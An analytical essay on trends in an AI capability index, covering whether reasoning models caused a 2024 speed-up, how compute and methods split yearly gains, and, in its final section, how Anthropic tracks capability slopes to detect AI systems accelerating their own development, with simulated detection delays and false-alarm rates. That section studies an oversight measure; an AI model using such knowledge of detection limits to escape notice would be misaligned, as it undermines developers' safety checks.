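The best-fitting breakpoint is 8 April 2024. OpenAI released the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September, five months after the breakpoint and 24 days after its 90% interval ended. Ho and colleagues still think reasoning models are the likely reason for the change. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI claims only that the speed-up "roughly coincides" with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes.

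The mismatch may come from the shape of the fit, because joined lines can only show a jump as an earlier bend. In the September 2026 fits by Epoch AI, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the other on 12 September 2024 and 7.8 points a year steeper. Traced backwards, the lines meet 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. Joined lines could therefore show a bend months before the first reasoning model even if nothing had changed until its release. (The crossing date is not a precise estimate. Without GPT-4, the lines meet in April 2023.)

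The table compares curve shapes fitted to the 17 records that produced the April breakpoint, including two new ones with a jump on 12 September 2024. The last column extends each fit to the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5.

| Shape | Slope, points a year | Squared error | Forecast for 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 10.9 | 237 | 156.9 |
| Jump, same slope before and after | 8.8 | 161 | 156.0 |
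| Two joined lines, bend on 8 April 2024 | 8.3, then 15.5 | 138 | 162.9 |
| Jump and a new slope | 8.3, then 13.5 | 133 | 161.1 |

A jump with a new slope at the date of OpenAI's launch fits slightly better than the joined lines, whose bend was dated by a search. Both models have four parameters. The April breakpoint is therefore weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

The Gemini 1.5 Pro record, which is apparently misdated, also makes the best-fitting bend earlier. Replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in the later edition, moves the bend to about 13 May. The squared error is then 141 for the joined lines and 128 for the jump with a new slope.

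METR's time horizons don't settle the date either. Epoch AI finds a 40% speed-up in their growth in October 2024, just after the launch. Another analyst refitted METR's data thousands of times, leaving out a fifth of the models each time, and about half of the breakpoints fell between late February and early May.

### What a jump means for a forecast

A one-off jump raises all later scores by the same amount and leaves the yearly gain unchanged, while a steeper slope increases the yearly gain. A forecaster who mistakes a jump for a steeper slope will overshoot by more each year.

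This mistake was easy to make at the end of 2025, when a seven-point jump with no change in slope fitted the 17 records nearly as well as the two shapes with a steeper slope (an AIC of 44.2, against 43.0 and 43.6). The 2026 records then made it possible to tell them apart. Both shapes with a constant slope forecast a score about six points too low for Claude Fable 5, while both with a steeper slope come within a point and a half. The forecasts use the older edition's scores, but later revisions were far too small to explain a six-point miss.

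The slope has therefore stayed steeper for almost two years since reasoning models arrived. Whether the change began with a jump in September or a bend in spring is important for identifying its cause, but makes little difference to a forecast.

### Fast progress without long reasoning

The best evidence against reasoning models as the sole cause is that several models without long chains of reasoning already seem to be on the faster trend. The scores of the four record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June rose at 11.5 points a year.

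These four non-reasoning models improved at nearly the later pace, but from a lower starting point. If the reasoning line is extended back to their release dates, all four are between 3.2 and 4.0 points below it. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model released in February 2025, is 6.2 points below, so the gap slowly widened. This pattern fits a jump in September on top of a smaller speed-up that had begun earlier. The earlier speed-up is uncertain because it depends on four models released within 16 weeks, at the end of GPT-4's long lead.

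A different index gives a similar result. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reduces five benchmarks to one general factor for 19 models, scaled from 0 to 100, and finds faster growth from about mid-2024, when reasoning models arrived. But GPT-4 scores 58, GPT-4o 86 and o1-preview 100, so two thirds of the rise from GPT-4 to o1-preview came with GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model released in May 2024. The scale probably exaggerates that share because it is built directly from scores on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which strong models had little room left to improve.

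Developers may have used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers before they trained models to write long chains of reasoning. Some observers suspected this because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming. Better training data could also have raised scores in spring 2024. There is little direct evidence for either explanation, because the companies disclose little about how they trained these models.

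### Causes that arrived together

The term "reasoning models" covers several changes. Epoch AI's April 2026 report lists three that came within a few months: more computing power used when answering (inference compute), heavier use of reinforcement learning, and the reasoning text itself. Better data is a fourth possible cause.

Pairs of related models give a rough idea of what the whole package is worth. These are ECI scores from September 2026:

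| Model that answers more directly | ECI | Reasoning counterpart | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) | 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | 141.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (Jul 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Jul 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
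| Kimi K2 (Jul 2025) | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | 146.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | 143.6 | GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | 158.7 | 15.1 |

The Qwen pair is the cleanest comparison, because Alibaba released both versions on the same day at the same size. They differ by 5.7 points, which is close to the 4.7-point jump at the frontier. The GPT-5.5 gap is much larger, as one would expect if reasoning methods had kept improving, although those two models may differ in more than how long they reason.

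DeepSeek's V3 also improved without long reasoning. Its March 2025 update scored 137.1, 4.0 points above the original, closing more than half the gap to R1. The gain must have come from better data or training, possibly including training on R1's outputs. The scores are uncertain by a few points, so the exact share of the gap closed is unreliable.

Comparing models at the same output length separates the causes more cleanly. Toby Ord does this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic probably developed it from. At equal length, the reasoning model is only slightly better. Most of its advantage comes from chains of thought about 30 times as long.

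Reinforcement learning also contributed to that advantage, by making the longer chains useful. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains come largely through longer outputs, but adds that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of extra thinking had made possible before. Because the two effects multiply, there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

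Reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared an open 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. After training, the model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. Only 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts, and some of those strategies might have appeared with more attempts. If frontier models behave similarly, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use its existing good strategies more often, and better pre-training (the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text) gives it more of them to use.

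Three kinds of evidence would help to tell the causes apart:

- Scores for successive generations at a fixed number of output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) would show how much of the slope comes from longer answers.
- Versions of one base model, trained on the same data with and without reinforcement learning, would isolate that step.
- Tasks whose answers computers can't easily check should show little speed-up if reinforcement learning was the main cause, and a clear one if better data was.

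The public evidence so far is limited and mostly concerns the third. Reinforcement learning could explain the speed-up in mathematics and programming, but few benchmarks outside those fields cover enough years for comparison.

### Was it a one-time bargain?

Even a slope that has lasted two years could be temporary. Developers began reinforcement learning on a tiny scale, so at first they could increase it tenfold at almost no extra cost. In Ord's illustration, o1's reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pre-training and o3's adds 10%, so the tenfold increase raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

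Reinforcement learning compute soon grew from its low base. In its data notes, Epoch AI puts it at about 10% of pre-training compute for o3, and between 10% and 100% for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord estimated that developers had scaled it up by a factor of about a million. He expected another factor of 10 or 100 to bring "another jump or two", after which further gains would take much more compute.

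His argument also relies on an estimate, inferred from OpenAI's published charts, that going from 20% to 80% on a typical reasoning benchmark takes 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. On ARC-AGI, one of the benchmarks that fit the inference estimate, that increase corresponds to about 13 ECI points. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning should then add about 3.3 points, and a tenfold increase in inference compute about 6.6.

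This rough conversion works well for the first reasoning models. Ord's evidence suggests that o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and GPT-5 about ten times as much as o3. The ECI rose by 4.4 points from o1 to o3 and by 2.9 from o3 to GPT-5.

This explanation fails for the gains since GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166, a point below the figure Epoch has given elsewhere, so the best score has risen by 16 or 17 points since GPT-5. At Ord's rate, that would take about 100,000 times as much reinforcement learning in 13 months, or about 300 times as much inference compute. The 10- to 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning that he thought feasible would have added only 3 to 7 points. Most of the recent gain must therefore have had other causes, or the same increase in compute must now add more points.

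Epoch AI had argued in February 2026 that it probably had. Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts without axis numbers. In one experiment at much smaller scale, a better training method more than doubled the slope. Models also came to need less text for the same result, which longer answers alone can't explain. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December.

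Research on the training itself doesn't reveal how close the limit is. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit an S-curve to a model's success rate R during a training run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used, R₀ the starting level, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B the steepness. The main alternative is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to two training runs and found them almost indistinguishable. They then extended the runs to nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code began to level off. Even a good fit to a single run is therefore weak evidence of what another tenfold increase in compute would do. A ceiling for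 one run also doesn't apply to the next, since developers can change the base model, the tasks and the method.

Some forecasts of a slowdown have already run into trouble. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and placed its midpoint in June 2025. METR's estimates around then were 91 minutes for o3 and 110 for Grok 4, so that curve should level off a little above three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the week of the paper, reached 12 hours, or 9 under METR's more cautious treatment. (METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, but hardly enough to close that gap.)

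Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which base ability and reasoning ability follow separate S-curves and multiply each other. It puts the midpoint of the reasoning curve at 6 June 2026. The percentage growth of an S-curve falls to half its initial rate by the midpoint. The ECI roughly follows the logarithm of the time horizon, so it should already have shown a slowdown, but its records from late 2025 to June 2026 rose at least as fast as the earlier ones. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast, and their point about fragility still holds.

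The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues more cautiously that growth will return to its older pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about ten times as long as the older trend implied. That gain, equal to about 15 ECI points, would remain even if growth then slowed.

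The ECI records up to September 2026 show no such return. Something new, such as help from AI systems in research, may also be replacing a fading effect. Globaia reports a METR estimate from November 2026 that progress at one company has about doubled. A slowdown that began now would also take a long time to show up in the scores. If the best score rose by only 8.3 points a year from GPT-6 Astra's 167, it would stay inside Epoch's prediction band until about the end of 2027.

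## How does ability rise with training compute?

If the training method stays the same, ten times as much training compute adds about 9 ECI points. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so this growth accounts for roughly 6 of the about 13 points that the best score gains each year. Better methods and data account for the rest. This split is much less certain than the total. Compute's share ranges from about a third to nearly two thirds, depending on how researchers estimate its effect.

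### Why one regression can't separate compute from date

The newest frontier models are usually also the ones trained with the most compute, which makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and release date by regressing ability on both.

Suppose that frontier compute grew by exactly 5 times every year and the best ability rose by 0.55 units a year. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, so if k is the coefficient on log compute and g is the yearly gain from better methods, every pair of values with 1.61k + g = 0.55 fits the data perfectly. Compute could account for all of the rise (k = 0.34, g = 0) or none of it (k = 0, g = 0.55), and more data of the same kind would not show which is right.

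Real data are less extreme, because developers keep releasing small models alongside large ones. Ho and colleagues used this variation to regress ability on both release date and compute. They found that ability rises by 0.37 units a year at constant compute (95% interval 0.29 to 0.46), which implies a k of about 0.12. When they regressed ability on compute alone, k rose to 0.22 (interval 0.19 to 0.24). The second estimate is too high because it includes the effect of methods that improved while compute grew. The first may also be wrong, since small recent models often differ from large older ones in more than size and date.

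Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem with two other measures of ability. One was the first principal component of a set of benchmarks, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. At the frontier, both measures rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute and with release date. R² was above 0.91 in all four cases, so a close fit can't show which variable matters.

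They also tested how well each variable predicted the benchmark scores of later frontier models. The entries are typical errors in percentage points:

| Route to the predicted score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute on two of the three routes. In a separate test on all 38 models, including those behind the frontier, compute did better, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for date. This makes sense because models released at the same time may be large or small. At the frontier, release date tracks both compute and methods. Forecasters therefore don't need to separate the two while both keep advancing at their usual pace, but they do once either pace changes.

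### Comparing models from one family

A better way to isolate compute is to compare models that differ in little else. Developers often train several sizes of a model with the same algorithms and data. For such a family, Ho and colleagues fitted

C = k ln F + b

where C is ability, F is training compute in FLOP, and b measures the quality of the training method, including its data. Within a family b is constant, so any difference in ability comes from compute and gives an estimate of k.

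Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate the compute coefficient for three families of open-weight models from Meta, with four models in each. The coefficient was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, with a mean of 0.168. They could not explain the low value for LLaMA 3.1. Distillation might have lowered it by making the small models unusually good for their compute, but as far as the researchers knew, Meta had not distilled them.

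Ten times the compute raises ln F by 2.30. With the mean value of k, ability rises by 0.168 × 2.30 = 0.39 units, or 9.2 ECI points, and doubling compute adds about 2.8 points. Across the three families, the gain from ten times the compute ranges from 6.6 to 11.0 points. A model that scores 50% on ARC-AGI should reach about 87% with ten times the compute. On WeirdML, which has a lower discrimination, a model that starts at 50% should reach 68%.

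These results come from 12 models, none of which is a reasoning model or a closed model from a leading company. Applying the results to today's frontier models assumes that compute raises those models' ability by about as much.

### Splitting the yearly gain

Once k is known, subtracting k ln F from a model's ability leaves b. Among frontier models that were not distilled, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The yearly gain in ability then has two parts:

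yearly gain = k × ln(yearly growth in compute) + yearly gain in b

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units a year, and better methods add 0.30. Together they add 0.57, close to the observed 0.55. In ECI points, compute adds 6.4 a year and methods add 7.1. Epoch AI's interval for the annual growth factor is 4 to 6, which would put compute's contribution between 5.5 and 7.2 points.

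The other values of k change the split considerably:

| Source of k | k | Points a year from compute | Points a year from methods | Total | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 4.6 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 33% |
| Mean of three families | 0.168 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 13.5 | 48% |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 14.0 | 49% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 13.8 | 55% |
| All models, date left out | 0.22 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 13.4 | 63% |

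(Totals come from unrounded values.)

The total barely changes because b is what remains after subtracting the effect of compute, so a larger k makes b rise more slowly. The match with 0.55 therefore shows only that compute in the data behind b grew at about the assumed rate, and is no evidence that 0.168 is the right coefficient. The table confirms this. Going from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.1 lowers k by 0.08 and raises the yearly gain in b by 0.14 units, which implies that compute grew nearly sixfold a year (e^(0.14/0.08)).

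The split also helps explain the speed-up in 2024. The slope rose by 7.2 points a year at Epoch's breakpoint, from 8.3 to 15.5. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 9.2 points, compute alone could explain this only if its growth had jumped from 5 times a year to about 30 times. Epoch's figures show no such jump, so most of the speed-up must have come from something else, such as reinforcement learning and longer answers.

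### An estimate that gives compute most of the credit

A much larger study seems to contradict the even split. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regressed scores from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, on training compute, with separate effects for each of three release periods and each major developer. They concluded that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier.

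The difference comes mainly from how much the top models' compute grew in their data, not from their estimate of compute's effect. It grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 in two and a half years, while growth of 5 times a year would give a factor of about 56. Their frontier started well below the real one, because the best model in their first period, which ran to September 2023, was Llama 2 70B, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March of that year.

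A rough recalculation brings the two results closer together. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. They also found that improvements in methods available to every developer, between the first period and the last, had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. A 5,000-fold increase in compute adds 2.9 to the log-odds and the shared methods add 0.7, so compute accounts for 81% of the sum. If compute had grown fivefold a year between the midpoints of the two periods, it would have added only 0.9, or 57% of the sum. The calculation leaves out differences between developers, but the 57% falls within the range in the table above.

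DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Even among one developer's models, after adjusting for release period, the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the 10th. The quality of a training method therefore depends on much more than its date, and a trend in b partly reflects which company happened to set the record and how well that model turned out.

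### How fast does the needed compute fall?

Researchers usually state algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given ability. The equation for a family leads directly to it. If an old and a new model have the same ability, then

k ln F₁ + b₁ = k ln F₂ + b₂

and so F₁/F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/k). With b rising by 0.297 a year and k at 0.168, the needed compute falls by a factor of exp(1.77), or about 6, a year.

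This factor is far more sensitive to k than the split is, because k affects it twice and inside an exponential. A lower k leaves a larger gain in b, and the formula then divides that gain by k. The k estimated from LLaMA 2 implies a fourfold fall each year, while the k from LLaMA 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall. Including the statistical error within each family, Ho and colleagues report a range of 1 to 50. The same uncertainty spans a smaller range in units of ability, with better methods adding 0.1 to 0.5 units a year at constant compute.

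Their other methods give a similar spread:

| Method | Yearly fall in needed compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from families, frontier of ability | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| k from families, models with the highest b | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| k from all models, frontier of ability | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Regression on compute and date | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Direct comparison of models with similar ability | about 10 times (median) | 2 to 400 |

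Including distilled models hardly changed the main estimate, giving a yearly fall of about a factor of 5. It also added a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a k of 0.15.

### The case for 16 to 60 times a year

In the direct comparison, a researcher picks a score, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that had reached it, and draws a line through their compute over time. This method needs no equation for ability. Ho and colleagues used it only as a check, because each line is based on few models.

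*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score falls. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The median across score levels was a fall by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave a factor of nearly 60. The overall estimate, which also drew on earlier work, was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The older standard estimate was a factor of 3 a year, based on data that ended in 2023 and covered only pre-training.

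Ho and colleagues distrust direct comparisons for lack of data, but the researcher made the fair objection that the k in their preferred method comes from just 12 models. But with the direct method, the starting model can determine the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models implies that the compute needed for that level of ability falls by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, a year. The figure is so large because xAI had used far more compute than that level of ability required.

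A commenter argued that the MIRI result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the researcher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter then accepted that their claim had been wrong.

The median of 16 is a better summary than the weighted average of 57, which depends heavily on one score level. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a score of 45 fell by about 30,000 times a year, based on six models released within seven months. Leaving out that level would lower the weighted average to about 25.

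The researcher and the commenter disagreed less than their exchange suggested. Both forecast how much compute would be needed by September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on Artificial Analysis's index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The researcher expected the compute needed to fall by a factor of 20, and the commenter by a factor of about 13. Artificial Analysis has evidently changed its scale, as GPT-6 Astra scores only about 57, so the forecasts can't be checked directly against today's scores.

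### Catching up is easier than leading

The MIRI estimate measures catch-up, meaning how little training compute developers need to reproduce an ability that some model already has. A later developer knows that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods and can train on the earlier model's outputs. These advantages don't help a company trying to surpass every existing model.

If k is near 0.168, the two rates must differ, given the frontier's slope. If they were the same, a 60-fold fall per year would mean that methods alone add 0.168 × ln 60 = 0.69 units, or 16 points, a year, which is more than the whole observed slope. A 16-fold fall would mean 11 points from methods and 6 from compute, which is still too much. With the LLaMA 3.1 coefficient of 0.12, a 16-fold fall does fit, at 12.5 points in total, but a 60-fold fall would still give more than 16.

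Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay giving its author's personal views, estimates a rate of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This estimate allows for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. At a k of 0.168, that rate and a fivefold annual growth in compute would together raise ability by 15.6 points a year, slightly more than the recent slope of 14.2.

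At 10 times a year, efficiency would have grown a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models have broadly similar designs. The author thinks that much of the gain came from better data. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered text and text written by other models, often aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. On this view, "algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name for b.

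### Some methods pay off only at scale

The equation for a family assumes that a better method raises b but not k, and so helps small and large models equally. If a new method raises k instead, its advantage grows with compute.

If two training methods do equally well at 10²² FLOP, but one has a k of 0.15 and the other a k of 0.20, the second is ahead by 2.7 ECI points at 10²³ FLOP and by 8.2 at 10²⁵. An analyst using the lower k would attribute this widening gap to b, so a developer who switched to the second method early and then only added compute would seem to be inventing better methods every year.

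Experiments suggest that some innovations in model design and training save more compute at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs by training small models with each. Epoch AI reports that the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Most of the other innovations tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale. The other big exception was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

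These experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10²³, so the exact gains at frontier scale are very uncertain. The transformer predates every model in the ECI trend, so the switch from the LSTM can't itself explain a rise in b since 2023. Still, if recent methods behave the same way, part of the gain that the split assigns to methods would disappear without growth in compute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to test for this effect.

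### What slower growth in compute would do

Growth in training compute will probably slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI finds have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027 (interval 2025 to 2029).

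If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow by 3.6 times a year instead of 5. With a k of 0.168, the ECI slope would be only 1.3 points a year lower. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5 times a year, the slope would drop from 13.5 to about 10.7 points a year.

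Both calculations assume that methods keep improving at their old pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes a more pessimistic view of METR's time horizon. It assumes that

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

so a slowdown in compute slows the whole trend in proportion. The paper estimates the past ratio from OpenAI's models and takes future compute from that company's own spending forecasts up to 2030. The ECI roughly follows the logarithm of the time horizon, so the same rule can be applied to its slope, with growth measured in logarithms.

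The last column of this table uses that rule, and the other three hold the yearly gain from methods constant. All entries are in ECI points per year.

| Yearly growth in compute | k = 0.12 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.20 | Whole gain in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.8 | 13.5 |
| 3 times | 12.7 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 9.2 |
| 2 times | 11.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| None | 9.5 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 0 |

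The choice between the two assumptions matters more than the value of k. If compute kept growing at its old pace, the next 20 ECI points would take a year and a half. If it only doubled each year, they would take about two years with steady progress in methods and nearly three and a half years under the proportional rule.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, and some ideas work only in large models, both of which favour the proportional rule. On the other side, the Epoch essay notes that ability had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Taken literally, the proportional rule would have predicted almost no progress. (Companies may have used more compute for experiments in the meantime, which figures for single training runs would miss.)

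### Compute that the figures leave out

Every estimate of k and b depends on knowing how much compute went into each model, and most leading companies no longer publish that. Outside researchers estimate it instead. A twofold error in F shifts b by 0.12 units, or 2.8 ECI points, which equals about five months of progress in methods. Errors matter even more in the direct comparison, because it relies on the models with the lowest compute, which tend to be those whose compute was underestimated. Early versions of the MIRI analysis gave a factor of about 200 a year because of a few wrong entries, including one for the small model Aya Expanse 8B.

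Distillation causes a different kind of error, because the usual compute figure for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. This makes b look higher than it would if the developer had started from nothing. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, and took about 3% as much compute to train. The MIRI researcher sees no reason to exclude distilled models from an estimate of catch-up, because later developers can use the teachers too. For an estimate of the frontier, excluding them makes sense, as far as anyone can identify them.

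Reinforcement learning has widened the gap in the data. The compute figures mostly cover pre-training, which was a reasonable shortcut when later stages used little compute. If a company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the real total is twice the recorded one. With a k of 0.168, this would add 2.8 points to the apparent gain from methods, assuming both kinds of compute are equally useful.

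F does not include the compute used to answer questions. At 9.2 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, the 4.7-point jump that came with the first reasoning models was equivalent to using about 3.2 times as much training compute. In the MIRI analysis, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, in its thinking mode, beat the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given ability would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model wrote so much more text for each answer that it cost more to run, so part of the apparent saving came from shifting compute from training to answering questions.

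Evidence on individual benchmarks suggests that these later stages matter most in mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a limit that 98% of open-weight models with a given amount of pre-training compute score at or below. It models this limit as an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit was 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and 56% on MMLU-Pro.

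The limit was fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next, three times, using data up to March 2025. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of new models at or below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, the limit kept rising. Models with only pre-training were close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH, so post-training could raise scores much more on MATH.

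Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that methods have improved unevenly across subjects than that they have improved slowly. The stable limits they found on four benchmarks seem hard to reconcile with methods that add 7 ECI points a year at constant compute. However, each check covered only the next period, usually three months, in which methods would add less than 2 points at that rate. Several models in the data can also share one base model, so some of the "new" models were probably older ones with new post-training.

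## Would the index show AI speeding up its own development?

If AI systems doubled the pace of AI progress and kept it there, a capability index would probably show the change within several months, but it could not show that AI was the cause. Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, has already begun rising faster once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic attributes that change to its human researchers, and outsiders disagree about whether the pace of progress changed.

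### Why the slope became a safety measure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards, including one for a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, this threshold would be crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automating research dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one.

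Anthropic used to rule this out with a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not be close to the threshold. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them. On one task it made a program run 399 times faster, and Anthropic rates a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of skilled work. Anthropic could no longer use the tasks to rule this out, so it began to track the slope of its models' ability scores.

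Anthropic cares only about acceleration that AI causes. More staff, better tools or more computing power can also raise a company's pace, and any of them could trigger a threshold based on the overall pace. Anthropic therefore uses the slope only to rule out acceleration by AI. If overall progress hasn't sped up, it concludes that AI hasn't caused a speedup, but if progress has sped up, someone has to find out why.

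### How soon a doubling would be visible

Ho and colleagues tested whether they could detect a speed-up in artificial data, where its true date is known. In a typical run, they generated 600 models spread over ten years. The models' true abilities rose at a constant rate until 2027 and then twice as fast, with some random scatter. The difficulty of 30 artificial benchmarks kept rising at the old pace. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores near 0% or 100%.

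They then ran their two-line test on these scores, treating the scores as real. The test raised an alarm if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold, such as 2.

With moderate noise and all models speeding up, detection came two to three months after the true change. Noise had the largest effect on this delay. Raising it eightfold, from half to four times the baseline, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection came 27% sooner when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the speed-up hardly mattered, which surprised the researchers. This is probably because a few new frontier models must come out before the fit can estimate a second slope, however steep it is.

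Detecting a speed-up would probably take longer in practice than in the simulation, which includes about 60 models a year that all follow the same trend. Real record-setting models have arrived every seven or eight weeks since late 2024, and a single company produces fewer. The published formula for the simulated abilities also adds scatter only before the speed-up. That may be a misprint, but if the simulation worked that way, the new slope was easier to see than it would be in real data.

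### What one alarm is worth

The test also gave false alarms on artificial data with no speed-up. The false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

Short final segments are probably the main reason. Suppose three records arrive over three months and scatter around the true line by 1.2 points, as recent ECI records do. A slope fitted to those three has a standard error of nearly 7 points a year, so a steady rise of 14 points a year could easily be estimated as 7 or 21. Searching for a breakpoint makes a false alarm even more likely.

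How much an alarm should change someone's mind depends on how likely a real doubling was beforehand. The table is based on the generous assumption that every real doubling sets off the alarm.

| Probability of a doubling before the alarm | After it, with 14% false alarms | With 38% | With 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 23% | 17% |
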